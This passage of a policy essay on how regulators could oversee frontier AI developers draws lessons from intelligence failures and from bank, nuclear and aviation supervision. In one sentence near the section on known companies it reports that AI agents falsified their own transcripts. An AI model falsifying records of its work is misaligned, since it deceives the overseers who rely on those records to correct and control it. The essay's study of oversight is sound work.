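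Government officials would not necessarily do better. The $71 million is about seven times the annual budget of the American testing centre, and ordinary federal pay is capped at roughly $200,000, far below what a developer pays an experienced researcher. A government salary also does not guarantee independence from politics, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. According to Curi, the White House prefers to let the industry regulate itself, and an official there said that companies worried about their models were fully able to "throttle" them.

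Officials' main advantage is legal power. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners after a critical report, but Anthropic could end METR's access. Knowingly giving false information to a federal official is a crime, whereas misleading a private evaluator usually is not. Officials can also hold security clearances, compare what several companies tell them and, if Congress allows it, order a company to change course. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Axios that the companies' efforts are good but depend on their goodwill.

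Congress could combine the two by giving approved evaluators a legal right of entry and requiring them to send unredacted findings to a regulator. Evaluators would supply much of the expertise, and companies could still keep research methods out of public reports. This would need fewer government specialists than the SAFE AI Act's plan to put officials inside the companies, but the regulator would still need some who could tell when an evaluator had missed something. The regulator should also choose or rotate the evaluators itself. Under the White House accord, each company picks its own outside auditors and has until 31 December to hire them.

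## The warning record of intelligence agencies and the FBI

A regulator that received METR's unredacted findings would still have to recognise the important ones and persuade somebody to act on them. Intelligence agencies have tried to do this for generations, and official inquiries have examined several of their worst failures in detail.

### Pearl Harbor and the limits of warning

Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American codebreakers could read secret Japanese messages, and Washington could predict most of Japan's diplomatic moves. The attack still came as a surprise. Roberta Wohlstetter's classic study of why, *Pearl Harbor* (1962), distinguished between signals, the reports that pointed to the attack, and noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading ones. Other intelligence suggested that Japan might strike Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, according to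 History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. Earlier false alarms had made Americans less alert, and planners doubted that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

Washington sent its Pacific commanders a war warning ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The army's commander in Hawaii thought sabotage was the main danger, so he parked his aircraft close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb.

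Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) argues that intelligence failures are inevitable, and that major ones come mainly from leaders' psychology, because leaders often dismiss correct estimates. Betts also doubts the usual remedies. For example, if analysts always report the worst case, leaders will either overreact or stop listening, and leaders have too little time to hear every competing view.

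If Betts is right, a better AI warning office would help only to the extent that the officials above it were willing to listen. But a government can still reduce the number of failures, even if some are inevitable.

### The summer of 2001

In the months before al Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders had plenty of general warning. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official 2004 report, counts more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden in the president's daily intelligence briefings between 20 January and 10 September. Most threats pointed overseas, where officials closed an embassy and moved warships out of port. Domestic agencies had no comparable plan. On 2 July the FBI asked police forces to "exercise extreme vigilance" but suggested no specific steps to prevent an attack. On 19 July its acting director, Thomas Pickard, told the heads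 of its field offices to have their evidence teams ready in case of an attack, but did not ask them to look for a plot.

FBI agents already had some leads. On 10 July Kenneth Williams, an agent in Phoenix, sent headquarters and two New York agents a memo warning that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He recommended that the FBI list the schools, build contacts with them, discuss his theory with other intelligence agencies and seek visa information on applicants. Nobody acted on the memo, and no manager at headquarters saw it before the attacks. The Commission did not think the memo could have exposed the plot, partly because Williams was worried about bombs on aircraft, not suicide pilots. But it might have led headquarters to take the next lead more seriously.

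That lead came on 15 August, when the Minneapolis office began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, who was training on a Boeing 747 simulator although he knew little about flying. Agents arrested him for overstaying his visa and wanted to search his laptop. They feared they lacked the evidence for a criminal warrant, so they sought an intelligence warrant, which required linking him to a foreign power. French officials connected him to a Chechen rebel leader, but headquarters officials did not think this was enough. When a headquarters agent complained that Minneapolis was trying to get people "spun up", the supervisor there replied that he was trying to stop someone from "taking a plane and crashing into the World Trade Center".

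The CIA's director heard about Moussaoui on 23 August, but Pickard did not hear about him until the day of the attacks. Two days after the attacks, British officials passed on new intelligence that Moussaoui had attended an al Qaeda camp. A terrorist already cooperating with the FBI could also have identified him if asked. The Commission thought that either piece of information would have settled the argument over the warrant.

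This complicates Betts's argument. Senior officials had heard the general warning, and some discounted it, but most never learned of the leads that might have made it specific. Nobody working on those leads connected them to the threats in the president's briefings.

### The wall between two kinds of file

The CIA had known since January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, held an American visa. He was not added to the State Department's watchlist until 24 August 2001. Four days later, an FBI analyst asked the New York office to find him. A criminal investigator who knew al Qaeda well wanted to join the search, but the analyst told him that the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations did not allow it. The investigator wrote back that "someday someone will die". The search was assigned to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and its "Routine"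 label gave him 30 days.

These rules, known as "the wall", had a reasonable purpose. A 1978 law let a special court approve surveillance for foreign intelligence, and officials worried that prosecutors would use the law to avoid the stricter requirements for a criminal warrant. In 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for passing intelligence to prosecutors. The 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* found that officials misunderstood them almost immediately. The procedures did not cover sharing between FBI agents, but agents came to believe they could give colleagues on criminal cases no intelligence at all. The FBI's deputy director had told them that sharing too much could end their careers. In fact, the criminal investigator could lawfully have joined the search for al-Mihdhar.

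An AI regulator could easily repeat this mistake if it kept confidential safety reports away from its enforcement lawyers, as aviation does. A cautious official unsure of the rule might withhold a report from a colleague who needed it to stop a dangerous release. The law should state plainly what officials may share in an emergency, and someone should answer their questions within hours.

### Rewards for closed cases

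The FBI was very good at solving crimes. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, agents traced the truck and arrested the man who had rented it when he came back for his $400 deposit. The 9/11 Commission called the investigation superb, but found that its success gave people the false impression that law enforcement could cope with the new terrorism. The public remembered the foolish man with the deposit better than the skilled bomb-maker. The trial had to establish only whether the defendants were guilty, not who else belonged to their network or what it might do next.

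Reactive enforcement can therefore achieve its aims and still leave a government complacent. A state that won a large settlement from an AI developer might likewise believe it had solved a problem that persisted at other developers.

| | Criminal investigation | Intelligence work |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A crime or a suspect | A question about what may happen |
| Use of information | Protect it for trial | Share it with anyone who may hold a missing piece |
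| Reason to wait | To collect enough evidence to convict | To learn who else takes part and what they plan |
| Sign of success | A conviction | An attack that does not happen |

The FBI measured performance by arrests, indictments and convictions, and it is hard to credit anyone for an attack that does not happen, so ambitious agents had reason to avoid long intelligence investigations. In 1998 the FBI's leaders made national security, including counterterrorism, their top priority, but in 2000 it still had twice as many agents on drug enforcement as on counterterrorism. By September 2001 it had never completed an assessment of the overall terrorist threat to the United States.

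*Spying Blind* (Zegart, 2007) traces these failures to organisational structure, culture and incentives. The FBI's 56 field offices largely set their own priorities. Its rules barred analysts from promotion to senior positions, and some analysts answered phones and emptied the rubbish. FBI officials received 92 presidential awards between 1992 and 2001, 54 for criminal work and only 14 for counterterrorism or counterintelligence. Williams told Congress that he had expected his memo to go to "the bottom of the pile".

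Zegart's best evidence comes from before the attacks, so hindsight cannot have shaped it. Between 1991 and 2001, a dozen unclassified studies made 340 recommendations for improving the intelligence agencies. The government fully carried out 35 of them and did nothing about 268. Many people had identified the problems in time, but fixing them was politically difficult, and presidents, Congress and the agencies had little reason to do it.

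Zegart's count of missed opportunities is less persuasive. She lists 12 chances the FBI had to disrupt the plot and 11 the CIA had, and treats their missing all of them as a sign that something fundamental was broken. But if either agency had used one of those chances to stop the plot, there would have been no attack to study. Suppose each plot produces 12 independent leads, an agency has a 20 percent chance of following up each one, and following up any of them stops the plot. The agency would miss all 12 in about 7 percent of plots (0.8^12 ≈ 0.07), but an inquiry into a successful attack would always find 12 misses out of 12.

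### Warning methods that nobody used

The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* describes government failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The failure of imagination bears most directly on AI. After Pearl Harbor, analysts had developed methods much like the indicator list for automated AI research. The Commission concluded that these methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". It found that analysts had rarely applied them to al Qaeda, except to its efforts to get chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

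The 9/11 Commission reasoned that analysts who had thought through an attack with a hijacked airliner would soon have seen that the terrorists needed a suicide operative who could fly a large jet. Flight training would have been an obvious indicator, and both the Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui case would have matched it. This reasoning is convincing, but it benefits from hindsight. The FBI was also receiving threats against shopping malls and power plants, and analysts would have needed a separate list of indicators for each.

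### Posner's separate agency

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in *Remaking Domestic Intelligence* (2005) that the FBI could not solve this problem by reforming itself. He wanted a domestic intelligence agency without the power to arrest, modelled on Britain's MI5. In his view, detectives want to make an arrest and close the case, while intelligence officers may learn more by leaving a suspect free and watching. An agency that does both will tend to promote the people who produce convictions.

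The Moussaoui case gives some support to this view. Zegart criticises the Minneapolis agents for arresting him when they might have followed him to the other plotters. But the agent in charge wanted to stop Moussaoui from learning anything more he could use in an attack, which was also sensible. A separate agency would still have had to choose between these risks.

A separate domestic intelligence agency would also create another boundary across which officials could fail to share information. Some of the worst failures of this kind in 2001 were between the CIA and the FBI, which were already separate. MI5 has also missed plots. During an earlier investigation, its officers had come across two of the four men who bombed London in July 2005, but had given other suspects priority. For AI, Posner's argument seems a better reason to give analysts their own managers and promotions within a regulator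 than to create a second regulator.

### The FBI's unfinished change

The FBI remained a single agency and tried to become an intelligence organisation, but progress was slow at first. A year after the attacks, its second-in-command complained that some field offices still did not treat counterterrorism as their top priority. By 2005 the bureau had spent $170 million on an electronic case-file system that did not work.

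At Congress's request, Hoffman, Meese and Roemer (2015) reviewed the bureau's progress in *The FBI*. They found that it had placed analysts in field offices, set up a process for ranking threats, and lengthened new agents' training from 16 weeks to 21 to include national security. But they found "a significant gap" between the principles of its intelligence programmes and how well those programmes worked in practice. Analysts in the field still did more to support individual cases than to study broader threats. The reviewers' staff reported administratively to the FBI, which might have made the review lenient, so this criticism is somewhat more credible.

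In December 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that, before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, the FBI had not asked all its field offices what their informants knew. The FBI had prepared in other ways, but it had skipped much the same basic check that Pickard had skipped in 2001.

An AI regulator would start without the FBI's decades of criminal casework, but it could develop the same habits within a few years if it hired mostly litigators and judged them by the fines they won. Legislators who want the regulator to anticipate problems should set its staffing and promotion rules at the start, because the FBI found its own hard to change later.

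### Iraq and the opposite error

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no chemical or biological stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

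The analysts had reasonably assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons, since it had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and deceived UN inspectors in the 1990s. But they then took a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well. Their judgement about mobile biological laboratories relied heavily on a single defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. State Department analysts disagreed about the nuclear programme, and Energy Department experts doubted that some aluminium tubes were meant for it, but their dissents barely changed the main conclusion.

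A failed search should have made the analysts less confident. Suppose they were 90 percent sure that Iraq had stockpiles, and that each round of inspections had a 60 percent chance of finding them if they existed. After three independent rounds that found nothing, their confidence should have fallen to about 37 percent. If they had decided in advance that an empty search showed only that Iraq hid its weapons well, no inspection could have lowered their confidence.

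Analysts who watch AI companies could make a similar mistake. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment might have hidden something alarming or only protected its research methods. An official who assumed the worst would treat every redaction as confirmation. Unlike the analysts of 2002, a regulator with legal access could read the redacted passages.

### The warning about Ukraine

The American warning before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 was a clear success. By November 2021 officials had concluded that Russia was probably preparing a large invasion, and President Biden sent the CIA's director to Moscow to warn the Kremlin. Satellites showed troops gathering near the border, and in January officials noticed that Russia had moved blood supplies there, which an army rarely needs for an exercise. The United States and Britain declassified much of what they knew. On 18 February Biden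 said he was convinced that President Putin had decided to invade, and Russia invaded six days later.

The warning did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, though it helped allies prepare sanctions and send weapons. French and German officials doubted that Russia would carry out a full-scale attack, partly because they remembered Iraq. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, worried in public that the warnings would cause panic. American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, so they judged Russia's intentions much better than its army's ability. Analysts monitoring AI companies could similarly be right that a company was about to release a dangerous model and wrong about how much harm it would do.

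Publishing the evidence early probably helped, because journalists could compare the claims with commercial satellite pictures.

### Fusion centers

After 2001, American states and cities set up fusion centers, offices where local and federal officials combine information about threats. In 2012, a Senate subcommittee examined 610 reports that federal officials at the centers had drafted over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. Reviewers at the Department of Homeland Security had cancelled 188 of them, some because they contained nothing useful and others because they might have violated people's rights. One cancelled report concerned a leaflet that told members of a motorcycle club how to behave when police stopped them.

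The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt a plot. The department could not say exactly how much federal money it had spent on the centers and estimated between $289 million and $1.4 billion. Officials replied that the inquiry was out of date and overlooked the help the centers gave local police. That help may have been valuable, but it was not the main reason Congress had funded the centers.

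The centers had information and staff but often no clear question to answer. A state office that collected every minor AI incident could end up in the same position, especially if legislators judged it by how many reports it produced. A better measure would be how often a report led an official to test a model, warn another developer or change a rule.

### A biased sample

These cases cannot show how often warning works, because inquiries usually follow disasters and an agency that stops a plot may keep its methods secret. The US Army War College's War Room, introducing an interview with Betts, notes that successes such as thwarted attacks far outnumber failures but attract less attention.

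Agencies can also exaggerate successes that outsiders cannot check. In 2013 NSA officials said their surveillance programmes had helped disrupt dozens of plots. A federal oversight board then examined one of these programmes, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

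An AI regulator could collect better evidence from its first day by recording each warning with a probability and a date, along with what officials did about it. It could later ask outsiders to score a random sample of its record, including quarters in which it issued no warnings.

### From hidden enemies to known companies

Much of the secrecy and guesswork in intelligence work is unnecessary for overseeing frontier AI developers. Al Qaeda hid its members and Iraq restricted what inspectors could see, but a frontier developer has a known address, employs lawyers and wants to keep selling its products. Officials with supervisory powers can ask it questions directly. They rarely need to leave a suspected problem alone to learn more, as intelligence officers sometimes do with a terrorist cell.

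Watching so few companies also reduces the noise that Wohlstetter described, but does not remove it. OpenAI had to review billions of agent runs to find the Medicare breach. Some adversaries stay hidden, including spies who steal model weights, foreign laboratories and users planning an attack. Models can be deceptive too, as the agents that falsified their own transcripts showed. Officials will still need some intelligence methods for these dangers, even when the developer cooperates.

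The organisational lessons transfer more easily, because they concern the people doing the monitoring. In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the NSA, the Super Intelligence Force and California's emergency office may each know part of what is happening at one developer, but no law makes any of them responsible for combining what they know. An engineer's report to California, a worrying test result in Washington and a classified warning of attempted theft could remain unconnected in three offices, much as the Phoenix memo, the Moussaoui file and the search for al-Mihdhar did in 2001.

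## The record of bank, nuclear and aviation supervisors

Bank, nuclear and aviation supervisors have advantages that the CIA and the FBI lacked in 2001. They know which companies to watch, can demand records, and often work beside the people they oversee. Wills wants AI supervisors to have similar access. But several disasters have happened while officials with that access were supervising, and later inquiries reconstructed what those officials knew.

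### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited money they had raised from investors. The bank put much of it into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Ninety-four percent of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

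The Federal Reserve (the Fed) had about 20 people supervising Silicon Valley Bank. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings (formal demands to fix a problem), about three times as many as similar banks, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Fed's April 2023 review.

| Date | What Fed staff did | Time before failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals | 16 months |
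| 31 May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit | 9 months |
| 17 August 2022 | Downgraded the bank, for the first time since at least 2017 | Almost 7 months |
| 15 November 2022 | Issued a finding on how the bank modelled interest-rate risk | Almost 4 months |
| 14 February 2023 | Named the bank in a briefing to the Fed's Board as one with significant risks | 24 days |

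Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors kept waiting for more evidence. In November 2021 they thought the bank's liquidity problems were fundamental, but colleagues had rated the bank satisfactory only that July, and the supervisors doubted they could reasonably change the rating so soon. The Fed then postponed the next rating so that staff could gather enough support for a downgrade, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. Staff later spent more than seven months drafting an enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

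Supervisors also misjudged which problems mattered most. Examiners noticed weaknesses in the bank's handling of interest-rate risk in 2020 and 2021 but only gave advice. In April 2022 the bank dealt with a breach of its own risk limit by changing an assumption in its model, which left the actual risk unchanged. Of the 31 open findings the Federal Reserve lists, 13 concerned computer systems, data or information security, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. As late as January 2023, Fed staff thought they might raise or lower the bank's liquidity rating, depending on withdrawals (Federal Reserve, *Additional Topics*).

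People at the Fed still disagree about why supervisors were so slow. The 2023 review partly blamed a change in policy after 2018, when Congress eased the rules for mid-sized banks. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. A new review by the consulting firm Starling rejects that explanation. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced its preliminary findings in September 2026, as Liezel Once (2026) reports in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*. Starling found that supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the bank's vulnerabilities by March 2022, but that examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong, and that nobody was sure who had the authority to decide.

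Both explanations come from people with something at stake. Michael Barr, who oversaw the 2023 review, had been in charge of supervision since July 2022. Bowman had voted for the looser rules that Starling cleared. Senators wrote in a June letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that Starling appeared to have deep connections to Randal Quarles, who had designed those rules. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary findings as mainly an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so they add little new evidence.

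The two reviews agree that supervisors saw serious problems and waited too long to act, as they had before. According to the Federal Reserve, its inspector general studied 35 bank failures from 2009 to 2011 and found that in many of them, examiners decided to act only when it was too late to reverse the bank's decline. A 2018 rule change came too late to explain those earlier delays, but it may have left Silicon Valley Bank weaker. Under the previous rules, the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and would have had to respond.

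Bowman has also said that none of the 54 findings issued since 2019 required the bank to address its core financial risks, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). This is a little unfair to the examiners who wrote six findings on liquidity, though they asked for better plans, tests and limits rather than more cash. A witness affiliated with the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, similarly told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners needed to redirect their attention to core risks and that tougher supervision alone would not be enough. The industry has an obvious interest in that view, but the list of findings supports it. An AI supervisor could make the same mistake by demanding tidier test reports from a developer whose safeguards did not work.

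### Madoff's unchecked trades

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money while pretending to trade shares. Between 1992 and 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received six substantial complaints related to his business. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who had tried to reproduce Madoff's returns and concluded they were impossible, first complained in 2000. In 2005 he sent the agency a list of about 30 warning signs. The fraud ended only in December 2008, when Madoff confessed to his sons and they reported him.

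The SEC had responded to the complaints with three examinations and two investigations, which the agency's inspector general later reviewed in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009). Staff repeatedly accepted Madoff's answers without checking them with anyone else. Examiners once drafted a letter asking the industry's self-regulatory body for independent records of his trades, but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the clearing house that should have held his clients' shares. He expected them to check it and expose him within days, but they never followed up.

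Two SEC teams, one in Washington and one in New York, even examined the firm without knowing about each other until Madoff told them.

The inspector general found no evidence that a financial or other improper connection to Madoff influenced anyone's work on these cases, according to the summary reprinted in beSpacific's *Executive Summary, Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's* (2009). The officials appear to have been honest and had the legal power to demand records, but they missed a fraud that a single inquiry to an outside party could have exposed. Many of them were inexperienced, and Madoff was famous on Wall Street. Their failure strengthens the case for checking a developer's compute figures against outside records.

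### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the cooling water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later estimated that the plant's defects had created about a 6-in-1,000 chance of damage to the reactor core over the previous year.

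The NRC had inspectors with offices at Davis-Besse, and the acid had left signs there for several years. Rust and boric acid kept clogging air filters, and a photograph from a refuelling shutdown in 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the reactor lid. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that resident inspectors had known about deposits and clogged filters but had not recognised what they meant. The NRC also regarded the plant as a good performer, so its staff had less reason to suspect a serious problem.

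Cracks at similar reactors made NRC staff suspicious, and in late 2001 they drafted an order to shut the plant by 31 December. The owner, FirstEnergy, objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until 16 February. The NRC's inspector general found that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown, and that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The NRC's chairman rejected the criticism. FirstEnergy had misled the agency about its earlier inspections of the lid, and later paid $28 million to settle a criminal case.

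Six more weeks probably made little difference to a hole that had taken years to form. The more serious failure was that people overlooked the evidence for so long.

### Boeing and its in-house certifiers

American law lets the FAA appoint a manufacturer's employees to check much of the manufacturer's work on the agency's behalf. Boeing's unit for this had about 1,500 employees, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

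Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS would move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change before they certified the aircraft in 2017.

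People at Boeing had seen the danger much earlier. In a simulator test in 2012, a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result catastrophic. The Democratic staff of the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that several of the FAA's representatives inside Boeing knew about this test, but the staff found no evidence that they had told the agency. Some may have been afraid to speak up, as 39 percent of the representatives who answered a 2016 company survey said they had perceived undue pressure.

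After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA could no longer blame a lack of information. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. They assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly to the malfunction now that the FAA had warned airlines. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the second crash came three months later.

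In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who could represent it inside a manufacturer, and prohibited companies from interfering with those employees. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled its bolts. The head of the FAA told senators that his agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on paperwork audits. The accident suggests that the FAA still knew too little about what happened on Boeing's factory floor, though it is not a fair test of the 2020 certification rules because it came from a manufacturing fault.

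### Iraq's undeclared programme

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Before 1991 its inspectors mostly compared the material a country had declared with the country's own records. They visited Iraq's main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and reported nothing seriously wrong.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much stronger powers in Iraq. They discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme that had been running for most of a decade. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that Iraq had not declared and that routine inspectors did not enter. The IAEA had the right to request special inspections elsewhere, but it rarely did so and had little outside intelligence about where to look.

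The IAEA's member states responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that more than 140 countries now apply. A country that accepts it must also declare nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and some exports. Inspectors can visit many more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium. They use this access, along with satellite images and trade records, to search for activities the country has not declared.

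Some evidence suggests that this works. In 2004, soon after its protocol took effect, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium. In 2019 inspectors found uranium particles at an undeclared site in Iran, although Israel had already publicly named the site. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021, and the IAEA could no longer monitor much of the programme. A country can refuse or abandon the protocol, whereas an AI developer that wants American customers has to obey American law. An AI regulator that examined only the models on a developer's own list could miss others, just as the inspectors at Tuwaitha missed undeclared nuclear work.

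### Sharing data to prevent crashes

In the late 1990s, American officials, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to cut the fatality risk on US airlines by 80 percent within ten years. Members studied past accidents, estimated how many each possible change would have prevented, and agreed to make the most useful changes. They later added data from ordinary flights and confidential reports from crews to find hazards before they caused a crash. By the team's own figures, the risk fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008.

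A fall of that size is unlikely to be luck. Suppose the old rate would have brought ten fatal accidents in ten years. Chance alone would produce two or fewer about 0.3 percent of the time. But airlines were also buying newer aircraft, and flying became safer in other countries too. No comparable group of American airlines went without the changes, so nobody can say how much of the 83 percent fall the team caused.

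The evidence is better for particular measures, such as equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into high ground. The FAA required it on airliners by 2005, and such crashes have since become very rare among American airlines. The equipment's inventors and the legal requirement deserve some of the credit.

AI developers would find this harder to copy. Airlines had a common interest because a crash frightens everyone's passengers, and they could measure progress by counting deaths. Developers are warier of sharing data with rivals, and they have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, so they could not set a target such as an 80 percent reduction.

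### Material and cultural capture

Officials who see a problem and do nothing may be captured, even if nobody has bribed them. Material capture works through self-interest, as when an examiner goes easy on a bank that might hire her, or an agency protects the companies whose fees fund it. Cultural capture, an idea developed by the legal scholar James Kwak, works through identity, status and friendship. An examiner who spends years among clever, likeable bankers may come to see risk as they do, without expecting any reward.

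The case of Silicon Valley Bank hints at both conflicts of interest and cultural capture. Its chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, whose staff supervised the bank, until the day it failed. Directors like him have no role in supervision, and the Fed's review found no evidence of unethical behaviour. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reports critics' view that the public record did not cover conflicts of interest in enough depth. The evidence for cultural capture goes back further. A 2009 review for the New York Fed described supervisors as too deferential, particularly when banks were making money. But deference is hard to distinguish from ordinary caution, because an examiner who feared being wrong may have been protecting herself rather than the bank.

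Rotation is a common remedy. The NRC moves its resident inspectors to a new plant after at most seven years, and the Fed's 2023 review suggested moving examiners between groups of banks. The best evidence comes from state-chartered banks, where federal and state examiners take turns on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in 2014 that federal examiners downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state examiners. This is good evidence that a second, more distant examiner can be tougher, though it does not directly test rotating staff within one agency. New examiners also know less about the institution they supervise. The team that took over supervision of Silicon Valley Bank in 2021 needed considerable time to form a view of the bank.

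Outside review helps only if the reviewers are independent of the agency they review. The Fed staff in Washington who helped decide large banks' ratings also took part in grading the San Francisco Fed's supervision, and they rated its oversight of large banks "Strong" for 2022. Starling works for the Fed, and in September it could not publish its full report without the Fed's permission. Aviation has a better model in the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and can publicly criticise the FAA because it is not part of that agency.

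The most convincing experiment concerns who chooses and pays the inspector. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a trial with 473 factories. For about half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most, but it is still a strong reason to worry about the White House accord, under which each AI company picks its own auditor.

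Higher pay for supervisors has not had a comparable test. American bank regulators already earn more than most civil servants, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors still hesitated to act, but lower salaries might have attracted weaker staff.

Cooling-off rules are meant to keep supervisors from going easy on a company in the hope of a job there. A senior American bank examiner, for example, generally cannot work for a bank she recently supervised until a year after leaving the government. In a 2015 study of 336 SEC lawyers, Ed deHaan and colleagues found that those who later joined private law firms had on average pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill. They also found some evidence that lawyers who left for Washington firms that defended clients against the SEC had been softer in enforcement. A short ban on joining a company one has just supervised therefore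 seems reasonable, but a long ban on joining any frontier developer could deter many good applicants from working for an AI regulator, because few other employers want their expertise.

None of these rules protects examiners from their own superiors. In 2026 senators asked Bowman about reports that she might have pressured examiners or removed them from their roles after bank executives complained to her, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*. Bowman has cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30 percent. After Starling's findings, the Fed told examination teams to send its supervision leaders a monthly list of matters they were unsure whether to act on. This makes it harder for examiners to keep a concern to themselves, but examiners who fear those leaders may leave matters off the list.

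A legislature can instead limit officials' discretion. Since 1991, American law has required regulators to restrict a bank once its capital falls below set levels. This did not help at Silicon Valley Bank. *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (Times of Oman, 2026) notes that the unrealised losses on the bank's securities exceeded its capital. Accounting rules let the bank leave those losses out of its official capital figure. An AI law could likewise require a pause when a model passes a certain test, but developers or officials could end up monitoring the wrong measure.

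### Failures to collect, interpret and act

More access would have helped most in Iraq and before the first 737 MAX crash, because inspectors lacked the crucial facts. It would have helped little at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors needed clear authority and a deadline. An AI law that provides only for access would therefore not solve the problem those supervisors had. Like the intelligence cases, this sample cannot show how often overseers fail.

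| Case | Collecting | Interpreting | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | Mostly succeeded | Underrated interest-rate risk until late 2022 | **Main failure:** delayed downgrades and never delivered the enforcement agreement |
| Madoff | Received detailed tips but never obtained independent trading records | **Main failure:** believed his explanations | Closed its cases without finding the fraud |
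| Davis-Besse | Inspectors saw warning signs, though the company misled the NRC | **Main failure:** did not recognise what rust and acid meant | Let the plant run six weeks longer |
| Boeing 737 MAX, before the first crash | **Main failure:** key officials did not know how powerful the software had become | Accepted Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond | Certified the aircraft |
| Boeing 737 MAX, after the first crash | Had its own estimate of about 15 future crashes | Expected almost all crews to cope | **Main failure:** kept the aircraft flying |
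| Iraq before 1991 | **Main failure:** checked only what Iraq declared | Had little evidence to interpret | Rarely used its right to special inspections |
| Commercial Aviation Safety Team | Succeeded: pooled accident and flight data | Succeeded: ranked changes by likely benefit | Succeeded: airlines made the changes, though their exact effect is unknown |
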